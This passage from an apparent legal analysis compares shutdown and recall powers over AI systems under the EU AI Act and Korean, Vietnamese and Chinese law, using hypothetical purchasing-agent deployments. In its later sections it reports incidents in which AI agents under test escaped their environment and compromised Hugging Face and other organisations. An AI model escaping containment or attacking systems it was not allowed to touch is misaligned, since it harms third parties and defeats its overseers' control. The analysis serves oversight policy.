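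Systems that do only minor work within a listed use are exempt. They may perform narrow procedural tasks, improve work a person has completed, detect patterns in past decisions or prepare material for an assessment. The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as someone's reliability or likely performance at work.

All three versions of the purchasing assistant fall outside the high-risk class because buying office supplies is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act therefore doesn't require anyone to be able to stop even the scaffolded version, which has a company card, a supplier login and a second model to fall back on.

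Some uses are close to the boundary, though. The European Commission does not consider a tool for evaluating tenders high-risk merely because a self-employed person might submit one. It becomes high-risk if it in effect evaluates the person instead of the proposal. An assistant that compares printer prices is clearly not high-risk. But if an employee asks it to find someone to repair the printer, and it ranks self-employed technicians by their work history, it is doing something very similar to a job-matching platform that the draft classes as high-risk.

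### Ranking job applicants instead

Suppose the firm gives each assistant a stack of CVs and asks for the five best candidates. Annex III lists recruitment and selection, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The draft guidelines give a nearly identical example, a tool that produces a "top 5 candidates" list that recruiters can override, and class it as high-risk. A tool that only schedules interviews or checks a lawyer's bar membership can qualify for the exemption.

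In the prompted deployment, the firm only has to rewrite the system prompt. If the hosted assistant was not high-risk before, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c) by giving it a new purpose. The European Commission's text of *Article 25* doesn't require a technical modification, so one sentence in a prompt could be enough. The prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, as in the AlienChat case, but the firm still takes on the provider's duties, including the duty to design a way to stop the system.

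The developer then stops being the provider of that specific system. It normally has to give the firm technical documents, information about known ways the system fails, and the access needed for testing. But it has no duty to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its assistant into a high-risk system.

That exception could make the stop harder to build. The firm can stop sending CVs to the assistant, but the developer runs the tools, so a task that has already begun may continue. The firm may need the developer to provide a cancel function. If the developer's terms rule out high-risk uses, Article 25 gives the firm no right to that help, but the firm must still provide a working stop.

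The position is less clear if an employee pastes thirty CVs into the assistant without anyone changing its prompt. DLA Piper (2026) argues that users of multi-purpose tools set the purpose when they choose how to use them, and may take on a provider's duties if that use is high-risk. That goes further than the Act's definition, which refers to the purpose intended by the provider and treats foreseeable misuse separately. A standing prompt looks like a new purpose, but a single request seems closer to misuse. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle this.

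In the fine-tuned deployment, the firm is a provider even without Article 25, because it built the system around the downloaded model and put it into service under its own name. The small amount of compute used for fine-tuning, 10^21 FLOP, doesn't change this. The firm runs the servers, so it can build a stop that works. Under SB 1047, by contrast, nobody had a duty to be able to shut down this copy.

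Article 25 also requires the firm to have a written agreement with whoever supplies the model, setting out the information and assistance the firm will get. Suppliers of most free, open-source components are exempt, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The requirement is awkward for open weights, which people usually download without contacting the developer. The download licence might count as the agreement, though an ordinary licence doesn't provide for assistance.

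The scaffolded deployment shows the main advantage of regulating systems. The firm is again the provider, and its system includes the agent program and both models. The European Commission would assess connected components as a single system when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, and it applies the same principle to agents. A stop button that cut off only the first model would therefore not be enough, because the program would switch to the second.

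### General-purpose assistants

The analysis of the prompted deployment assumed that the developer's assistant was not high-risk to begin with. Whether it is high-risk depends partly on how the developer sells it. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 100* describes a general-purpose AI system as one that is built on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. Most office assistants of this kind could rank CVs if asked.

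The general part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies a system that the provider presents as broadly applicable as high-risk, unless the provider consistently limits its use or excludes high-risk uses. This applies in particular where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests them. For example, a developer that banned hiring decisions in its terms but showed a recruiter sorting CVs on its website would still be the provider of a high-risk system.

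If the final guidelines keep this rule, the developer might have to design a stop before selling the assistant, and the firm using it to rank applicants would only be a deployer. Because providers classify a system before it goes on the market, copies sold to customers who use the assistant only to buy paper would also include the stop. If the developer consistently excludes high-risk uses, the duty moves to the firm that writes the hiring prompt.

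The draft appears to treat elections differently. EPD's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, notes that the draft leaves out general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against being used to influence elections. The safeguards themselves count in that case, whereas the general rule focuses on the content of the provider's documents and advertising. A provider could reasonably ask why technical blocks on ranking CVs shouldn't count too.

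*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to identify. The draft addresses this by making vague descriptions count against the provider. That seems fair to customers, who can't easily judge whether a product sold for every use is suitable for hiring.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and the final version is due by the end of the year, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

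### Capable agents outside the list

A developer can avoid the stop requirement by excluding the listed uses clearly and consistently. The agent it sells may still write and run code, manage a company's servers and spend the company's money, because none of these abilities makes a system high-risk by itself. While preparing its proposal for the Act, before the current generation of agents existed, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

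Authorities have little power to fill the gap with orders. Article 79 sets out a procedure for AI systems that present a risk, but a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), an unofficial edition of the Act, limits it to high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that break the transparency rules. Even without that recital, an authority would need to find a breach before ordering a withdrawal under Article 79, and a system that is subject to no requirements cannot be in breach. The risk must also concern health, safety or fundamental rights, so an agent that spent all the firm's money on unneeded supplies would probably not qualify.

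An agent that emails people without disclosing that it is an AI might break the Act's transparency rules, but its provider could fix the breach by adding a disclosure and would not have to add a stop button. Other EU laws, such as those on data protection and product safety, may still apply, and the Act sets separate duties for companies that supply general-purpose models.

Uses that the Act does not list as high-risk can still be dangerous. In July 2026, as Perez recounts, about 1,200 agents broke out of their test environment while OpenAI was testing its models' cyber capabilities with reduced safeguards. Some 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Article 14 would probably not have required a stop button on those agents. Testing cyber capabilities is not a listed high-risk use, and the Act's exemption for research and testing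 before a product reaches the market may also have covered it.

### Does the stop reach the people who can see the harm?

Defenders of a use-based law can reply that the people closest to the harm should be the ones able to stop the system. A recruiter can notice that it has rejected every applicant with a career break. The model's developer sees text from thousands of customers and may not know that any of it concerns hiring. If the developer shut down the model, it would also stop products that were working well. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) similarly allocates duties based on principles that include control and foreseeability, with separate roles for model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers.

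This is a good argument for giving the recruiter a stop button, but it works less well for harms that emerge only across many decisions. A recruiter who reads the top five CVs may never see the applicants at the bottom of the list, and a small firm may hire too rarely to notice that a system disadvantages disabled people. The provider of a widely used recruitment tool has far more data. Article 20 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to act when they have reason to think a system breaches the rules.

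The person with the stop button also cannot always see the harm. In the July incident, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face was neither the provider nor the deployer of those agents, so even if they had had a perfect Article 14 stop button, Hugging Face would not have controlled it.

People near a stop button don't always press it, either. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. People walked past him and a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. To prevent this kind of inaction, the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to a trained person with authority to intervene. It also requires providers to help overseers stay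 aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For example, a recruiter who trusts a system's ranking may see no reason to stop it.

Even where the reply succeeds, it justifies only the choice of who controls the stop function, not the purchasing firm's lack of any right to one. That firm can see a runaway order as clearly as a recruiter can see a bad shortlist.

### Dates and technical standards

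The Digital Omnibus moves the starting date for high-risk systems on the Annex III list, which includes recruitment tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in regulated products, the date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay covers the classification rules and Articles 14, 20, 25 and 26.

Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, so authorities can already order the withdrawal of some risky systems. But the stop requirement doesn't apply to recruitment tools until December 2027, so an order against one before then would have to rest on rules already in force, such as the prohibitions or the transparency rules.

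The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Article 14 gives no response time or test procedure. Standards would set requirements that engineers can test, such as how quickly a system must halt or what it must do with unfinished tasks. Providers that follow a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reported that European and international bodies were still developing standards for testing human oversight. Without a standard, each provider must decide what a safe halt means for its own product and be ready to defend that decision to an authority.

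Some high-risk systems will not need a stop even after the new dates. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The exception suits machines built in identical units better than hosted software, which may change every week. A company that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 could try to rely on the exception, but replacing the underlying model a few months later might well count as a significant design change and make the stop requirement apply.

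## The EU AI Act's rules and powers over general-purpose AI models

Whether Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a stop button depends on what an AI system is for, so an agent that only buys paper doesn't need one, however capable it is. Chapter V separately regulates the general-purpose model inside that agent, whatever the agent's job, by placing duties on the company that supplies the model. The European Commission can ask such companies to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine them if they don't comply.

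### What counts as a general-purpose model

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Companies can't easily measure how general a model is, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative threshold. A model probably qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model above the threshold can still fall outside the definition, such as one trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech.

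Under Recital 97, the model rules still apply after someone turns the model into a system by adding an interface or other parts. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A from early 2025, explains that these rules apply whatever the model is eventually used for, while the system rules depend on the context.

In the prompted deployment, the developer supplies a model and an assistant built on it, so both sets of rules can apply to the developer. It couldn't avoid the model rules by selling only the finished assistant, because the Commission treats a model inside a chatbot or a mobile app as on the market. In the scaffolded deployment, the two developers have the model duties, and the firm is responsible for its agent program as a system. Writing a prompt or an agent program doesn't make the firm a model provider.

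### Duties to manage risk, but no required switch

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from most documentation duties.

Chapter V adds further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The open-weight model in the fine-tuned deployment took 20 times that much, so its developer has the extra duties and can't use the open-source exemption. The provider of such a model must:

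- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack

None of these requires developers to maintain a stop capability. The closest is the duty to mitigate systemic risks, which include problems in controlling autonomous models. A developer probably could not do this for a hosted agent without being able to switch it off. But the Act lets the developer choose the method, and it sets no response time or test for a switch.

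The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, gives more detail on how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but most of the providers concerned have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Providers that haven't signed must show that they comply another way and may receive more requests for information.

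The Code doesn't appear to prescribe a shutdown switch either, but it commits signatories to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall a model if they conclude that its systemic risk is unacceptable. To withdraw a hosted model, a company needs some way to cut off customers' access. That ability is narrower than SB 1047's full shutdown, which also covered training runs and every copy under the developer's control. A company could withdraw a model from sale while its own researchers kept running it.

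### How filters count

Sun and colleagues treat output filters as parts of the system when they discuss EU law, so it isn't obvious that a filter should help a company meet its duties as a model provider. While the experts were drafting the Code, the European Commission said it was an important question whether particular measures belong at the model layer or the system layer.

The final Code lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs among the ways to reduce systemic risk. Signatories should also consider the software around a model when they assess that risk. A developer can therefore meet part of a duty that applies to the model by changing something outside it.

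However, filters don't change a model's classification. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the European Commission will not accept an argument based on existing or planned safeguards. The Commission considers that the model still poses the risk and that the safeguards are part of how the provider manages that risk.

This approach suits the prompted deployment, where every request passes through the developer's filters. If the developer learned that customers' assistants were placing fraudulent orders, it could block those requests within hours and leave the rest of the service running. In the fine-tuned deployment, the firm runs the weights on rented servers and can leave out any filter. According to Recital 112, compliance may be harder after an open release. The Commission concludes that providers may need to deal with systemic risks before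 they publish the weights, and SB 1047 relied on the period before release for the same reason.

### The power to restrict, withdraw or recall

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with its basic duties, mitigate a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

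Article 101 allows a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

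Article 93 differs from the powers over AI systems in two ways that matter for a shutdown. First, Article 79 allows a withdrawal only after an evaluation finds a breach, while Article 93 requires a prior evaluation, and a "serious and substantiated concern", only for mitigation measures. Its wording sets no such condition for a withdrawal or recall, although the measure must still be necessary and appropriate. Second, Article 93 applies whatever the model is used for, so the Commission could ask for the recall of a model that runs only purchasing agents.

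Article 93 sets no deadline for compliance, and a structured dialogue could take weeks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, provides a quicker route. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that at first sight points to a breach.

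The same regulation lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure when evaluating it. The Commission can also demand all the access that the provider's own employees have, or more. This access is for testing, and the Commission still depends on the provider to stop a model, though it can sanction the provider with a fine.

Under Article 93, the Commission could also seek a shutdown capability that Chapter V doesn't itself require. If an evaluation raised serious concern that a developer couldn't halt its agents, the Commission could request a working shutdown method as a mitigation measure, or make binding the developer's promise to build one. The resulting duty would apply only to that developer and model, and only after the Commission had found a problem.

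### When a modified model has a new provider

Article 93 applies to providers, so the Commission has to know who the provider of a modified model is. Under Recital 97, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when. The Commission specified this in guidelines that it published in July 2025 and formally adopted that November, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025).

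In principle, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

Training the open-weight model in the fine-tuned deployment took 2×10^26 FLOP, a third of which is about 6.7×10^25. The firm used 10^21 FLOP to fine-tune it. If the firm couldn't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it would instead compare its own compute with a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic-risk models.

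| Rule | Threshold for this model | The firm's fine-tune as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, original training compute known | 6.7×10^25 FLOP | 1/67,000 |
| EU, original training compute unknown | 3.3×10^24 FLOP | 1/3,300 |
| SB 1047 | 3×10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | 1/30,000 |

The firm is far below every threshold. At the prices assumed for SB 1047, it spent about $1,400, while reaching the EU threshold would cost about $93 million. Oddly, the fallback means that a company that used 10^25 FLOP to modify this model would become a provider if it couldn't estimate the original training compute, but not if it could.

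The threshold applies only to companies other than the model's original provider. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Orrick, notes that further development by the original provider never creates a new model, however much computing it uses. The European Commission regards everything the provider does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

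It is less clear who modifies the model when a firm fine-tunes it through the developer's hosted service, because the firm supplies the data and the developer's computers adjust the weights. The Commission would decide case by case and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. That would suggest the developer is the modifier, since it holds the weights before and after fine-tuning.

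### Duties below the threshold

In the fine-tuned deployment, the original developer keeps its duties for the model it released. The firm has no duties as a model provider and doesn't have to assess how its fine-tuning changed the model's systemic risk. It is still the provider of the system it built, and if that system is high-risk, it has the duties that apply to providers of high-risk systems.

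If the firm had crossed the threshold, its documentation, copyright policy and data summary would have needed to cover only its own changes. But because the original is a systemic-risk model, the firm's version would have been one too, and the firm would have had to notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, and report incidents.

The Commission gives several reasons for setting the threshold so high. Training compute is fairly easy to estimate. A heavy modification tends to involve a lot of new data, which makes the copyright and data-summary duties relevant. And the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect systemic risk. The last reason implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, including those customers make to downloaded copies.

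The threshold is relative because training a large model on new data takes more computing than training a small one on the same data. A fixed threshold would therefore treat identical modifications differently depending on the model's size. The European Commission adds in its FAQ that the high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without heavy regulation, and it admits in the guidelines that few modifications may currently meet it.

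Critics, including Sun and colleagues, object that compute is a poor measure of how a model has changed, since light fine-tuning can be enough to remove its safety behaviour. Almost a year after the guidelines appeared, Teichmann still describes the threshold as a significant grey area and suggests looking at how much the model's behaviour changes, or whether someone has repurposed it for a high-risk use.

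A behavioural test would be closer to the Commission's principle but harder to apply. The firm can quickly check its computing bill, but few small companies can run the tests needed to find out whether a fine-tuned model has become more likely to help with a cyberattack. A workable compromise would keep the compute threshold and add a duty for anyone who deliberately removes safeguards.

The guidelines treat the one-third figure as only an indication, so the Commission could decide that a $1,400 fine-tune that stripped out a model's refusals had significantly changed its systemic risk. But the frequently asked questions say that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A small company that read this and used less would reasonably conclude that it had not become a provider.

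Another weakness of the relative threshold is that a company could modify this open-weight model with 6×10^25 FLOP and stay below it. That is six times the training compute at which the Act presumes that a model built from scratch poses systemic risk. SB 1047 would have treated the same company as the developer of a new covered model, since the work would have cost far more than $10 million.

### What a recall would reach

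Article 93 doesn't specify what recalling a model involves, and the Act's definition of a recall covers only AI systems. A model on the developer's servers never leaves the developer, and downloaded weights can't be usefully returned because the holder may have copied them.

Withdrawing a model is easy when the developer hosts it. The developer can refuse requests from customers in the EU, and the office assistant in the prompted deployment then stops working there. The Commission's power concerns the EU market, so the developer could probably go on serving customers elsewhere. If the Commission applied its broad view of what counts as the same model, the developer would also have to withdraw versions it had fine-tuned itself. SB 1047's fine-tuning clause left it unclear whether such versions were covered.

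Whether a product built on the model keeps working after a recall depends on how its maker designed it. A product that calls only the recalled model fails when the developer cuts off access. In the scaffolded deployment, the agent program switches to the second company's model and continues to place orders. The firm isn't a model provider, so the Commission can't use Article 93 to make it stop. The Commission would have to act against the second developer as well, and it may lack grounds to do so if nothing is wrong with the second model.

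If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, but another company builds the model into a product and sells that product there anyway, the European Commission would treat the second company as the model's provider. A recall request would then go to that company, which can at least stop its own sales and shut down any servers it runs.

The Commission can do little about weights that have already been downloaded. A developer that publishes its weights on another company's website is still the provider, so the Commission could ask it to have the files taken down. This would prevent new downloads from that site but wouldn't affect the firm's copy in the fine-tuned deployment.

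The firm's fine-tuned copy also shows how the one-third rule limits the recall power. Because the firm stayed below the threshold, its copy has no new provider. Arguably, the copy is still legally the original model and a recall covers it. But the Commission can address only the original developer, which has no access to the firm's servers. If the firm had used 67,000 times as much computing, it would have been a provider itself, and the Commission could have asked it directly to withdraw its version.

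A national authority could order the firm to stop using the copy in a high-risk system that breached the Act, but it normally could not do so if the firm used the copy in a purchasing assistant. A recall would therefore work best on models that developers keep on their own servers, and would come too late for a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

### Models that escape during testing

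The most prominent test of Chapter V so far concerns AI agents that had not been sold to any customer. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. Officials said both companies had informed the European Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

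In October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information about safety, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

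The companies have a possible defence in Article 2(8), under which the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. Some legal experts cited by Punto Informatico conclude that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

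The official's argument makes practical sense, since a test that breaks into other companies' computers no longer affects only the tester. But it is harder to reconcile with the Act's text. The exclusion ends when a company places a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a model can hack another company without anyone having supplied it.

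People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg a better argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development. That duty would have little effect if it began only at release. The Commission had already taken this position in early 2025, when it listed notification, documentation and risk assessment among the duties that can apply before a model reaches the market.

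The companies could answer that Article 55 binds providers, and that a model that never goes on sale has no provider. This argument would be stronger if they were testing an unreleased model from a new training run. Under the Commission's guidelines, all versions that a developer makes from one main training run are the same model. If a tested version shared its training run with a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission could argue that the model was on the market and that the exclusion had ended.

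The dates could also cause a dispute. Chapter V's duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026, after both companies had disclosed the incidents. The July 2026 procedural rules allow fines for up to five years after the conduct, and if the conduct is continuing, the five years start when it ends. The Commission will probably need to show that weak risk assessment continued into August 2026, because it promised in its guidelines to enforce the rules with fines against providers that were "not fully compliant on that date".

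Even if the Commission wins on all these points, a recall would be the wrong remedy for an agent that escapes from a test. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model affects its supply to the market, and an unreleased model has no customers. An interim order could delay the model's release, but the developer could keep testing it. The Commission would have to request mitigation measures to change how the tests are run, and Article 93 requires it to evaluate the model first.

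## Korea and Vietnam: duties on those who supply and run AI services

The European Commission can have a general-purpose model taken off the market, but that does little about an agent that is already running. Laws in South Korea and Vietnam deal more directly with AI systems in operation. Both cover companies that use an AI system as well as those that build or sell it.

### Korea's emergency shutdown

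Korea's shutdown rule is in Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which Korea rewrote in June 2020, before ChatGPT was released. The Act's 70 articles also cover data centres, internet addresses and access for people with disabilities, according to the contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2020).

Perez reproduces the official English translation of the article's main provisions:

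- The Minister of Science and ICT may publish minimum protection measures, including measures for an "emergency shutdown". This means shutting down both the operation of the technology and the services it provides to outsiders.
- The minister may recommend these measures to anyone who develops or uses the technology or provides services with it.
- The head of a central government agency may request any of these people to activate an emergency shutdown if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to.

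The request works as a stop order because the recipient must normally comply. But building in the ability to stop the system is only recommended. A company that never built a switch could argue that it has good cause to refuse because it can't comply. The quoted provisions don't define good cause.

Korea defines a shutdown more broadly than the EU defines a withdrawal, so a company that cut off its customers but kept running the AI internally would not have completed a Korean emergency shutdown. An agency doesn't first have to find a breach of the law or show that the AI is in a high-risk class.

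Only certain kinds of harm can trigger a shutdown. None of the three office assistants could trigger one by ordering too much paper, however much money that wasted. But if the firm were a clinic and its assistant started cancelling oxygen deliveries, that might trigger one.

In the prompted deployment, an agency could send its request to the clinic or to the model's developer. The clinic can stop the assistant by closing its own account, which affects nobody else. The developer could also close the clinic's account, but would have good reason to resist shutting down the model for all its customers.

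In the fine-tuned deployment, the agency should ask the clinic, which controls the rented servers. Article 60 covers users, so it doesn't matter how much computing the clinic used for fine-tuning.

In the scaffolded deployment, the clinic is again the right choice because it can shut down the agent program, whichever model the program uses.

### Why Korea's newer AI law adds no emergency stop

Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It mainly covers AI systems, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, and its duties fall on "AI business operators", meaning companies that develop and provide AI or offer products or services that use it.

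The Act has stricter rules for "high-impact AI". CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines this as AI systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas, such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Providers must assign people to manage and oversee these systems. Separate safety duties include having a system to monitor and respond to accidents. Perez points out that oversight and accident response both assume someone can stop the AI, but that the Act never requires this ability.

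The minister can order a company to "cease or correct" a violation, but only after an investigation finds one. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes this power more broadly, as allowing the ministry to suspend a service that threatens safety, but the Act's wording doesn't support that reading. A company might have to suspend a hiring tool until it assigned someone to oversee it, but the order would be based on the missing oversight. The minister could not use this power against a dangerous system that met every requirement.

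The ministry also plans to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or national damage, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*, and it is deferring fines for at least a year. After that, ignoring an order can bring a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. For a large AI company, that is far less than the EU's maximum fines.

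The new Act mentions the older law's emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to carry it out. Korea gave its agencies the power to demand a shutdown more than four years before it passed the new Act.

The Act would probably place no duties on the firm in any of the three test deployments, because the firm uses the assistant only internally. The developers of the hosted models are covered because they provide AI, but buying office supplies isn't a high-impact use.

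This changes if the firm sells its fine-tuned assistant to other companies. The draft decree applied the safety duties to systems whose "cumulative" training reached 10^26 FLOP and that met further criteria set by the minister. On a natural reading, the total includes the original training, so the assistant passes the threshold even though the firm added only 10^21 FLOP. The EU's one-third rule counts only the compute the firm added.

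Park's *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and others, asked the government in 2025 to apply the high-impact duties to systems, not models. If the duties applied to models, a developer might have to meet them just because one customer used its model to assess loans.

### Vietnam's duties for each actor

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. Perez says it assigns responsibilities for stopping AI more completely than any other national instrument surveyed. The law regulates AI systems, which it defines much as the OECD does, and gives separate duties to developers, providers, deployers and users.

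A developer is anyone who builds, trains or fine-tunes all or part of a model or system and directly controls its technical method, training data or parameters. A provider puts a system into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work, and a user interacts with a system or uses its output.

The main trigger is a "serious incident". VGP's English translation, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defines this as an event during a system's operation that causes or risks significant harm to life, health, human rights, property, cybersecurity, public order or the environment, or that disrupts information systems critical to national security.

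| Who acts | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and provider | Serious incident | Promptly fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system, and notify the authority |
| Deployer and user | Serious incident | Record and report it, and help to put it right |
| State agency | Serious incident, "when necessary" | May require suspension, recall or reassessment of the system |
| State agency | An inspection finds discrepancies or dishonest declarations | Require a new risk classification, more documents or temporary suspension of use |
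| State AI authority | It decides that a system already running before 1 March 2026 risks serious harm | May request that the system suspend or end operations during the transition period |

The incident duties also apply to low-risk systems and cover damage to property, so they could apply to an AI office assistant that spent a large part of the firm's money on paper. Neither the EU's stop requirement nor Korea's emergency shutdown would apply to that assistant.

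In the prompted deployment, the model's developer is also the provider, so it must act when there is a serious incident. The firm is a deployer, so it must report the problem and help. Unlike a deployer of a high-risk system in the EU, it has no express duty to stop using the assistant. The omission is odd, because the firm is likely to notice the runaway orders first and can close its account.

The firm in the fine-tuned deployment is a developer because it fine-tuned the model and controls the parameters, and the law sets no minimum amount of computing. The firm is also the provider if it puts the assistant into use under its own name. The duty to suspend therefore falls on the company that controls the servers, a clear advantage over SB 1047 and the EU's rules on models. Read literally, the law might give the original developer the same duty, but that developer could only correct or take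 down the published files.

In the scaffolded deployment, the firm built the agent program and puts the whole system into use, so it is again both developer and provider. It has to suspend the system, which cutting off one model wouldn't do. The two model companies may also count as developers, because the definition includes people who train part of a system.

The law has weaker requirements for making sure a system can be stopped. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can intervene, and deployers must preserve that ability. The law also states a general principle that people should be able to intervene in everything an AI system does, but it sets no specific design requirement for low-risk systems. A firm could be required to suspend its purchasing assistant and discover during the incident that it had no quick way to do so.

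The transition rule also, oddly, makes it easier for the authority to request the shutdown of older systems than new ones. Systems that were running before March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health care, education and finance. During that time, the authority can request a shutdown because a system is dangerous, without waiting for an incident. For a system launched in April 2026, it normally needs an incident or a problem with the classification. It would make more sense to keep the power to act on risk alone and extend it to new systems.

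### China: stopping the output

China's 2023 measures on generative AI are mainly about controlling information. According to the translation that Perez reproduces, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem through measures such as training the model further. The model and the service can both keep running. Regulators can order a provider to suspend a service only if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious.

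An unwanted order for paper is not illegal content, so the duty wouldn't stop any of the three assistants. It would apply if the firm offered its assistant to the public, making the firm the service provider, and the assistant began writing forged invoices.

In the prompted deployment, the firm could change the prompt or ask the developer to filter the output. In the fine-tuned deployment, it could also retrain the model. In the scaffolded deployment, the firm would have to block the invoices whichever model wrote them, because the duty applies to the output.

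Rules from 2026 for human-like services, such as companion chatbots, go further and require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit the service's functions or stop providing it, and to keep the relevant records.

### When the responsible company is abroad or unknown

Naming several actors in the law helps most when the agency cannot reach one of them. If a foreign company built the model behind a Korean clinic's assistant, the agency can ask the clinic to stop the assistant.

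That advantage disappears if a foreign company both builds and runs the AI. Vietnam's law applies to foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in the country, but a foreign provider needs a legal contact point there only for a high-risk system. If that system requires outside certification, the provider must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. A foreign provider of a low-risk office assistant needs none of these.

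Korea's AI Framework Act covers foreign systems that affect Korean users or markets. Cooley lists the thresholds above which a foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local agent:

- total revenue above 1 trillion won in the previous year
- revenue from AI services above 10 billion won in the previous year
- more than a million average daily users in Korea during the last three months of the previous year

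The agent answers government inquiries and handles safety reports, but the role doesn't give it access to the company's servers. A small foreign company may not need an agent, even if its product is dangerous.

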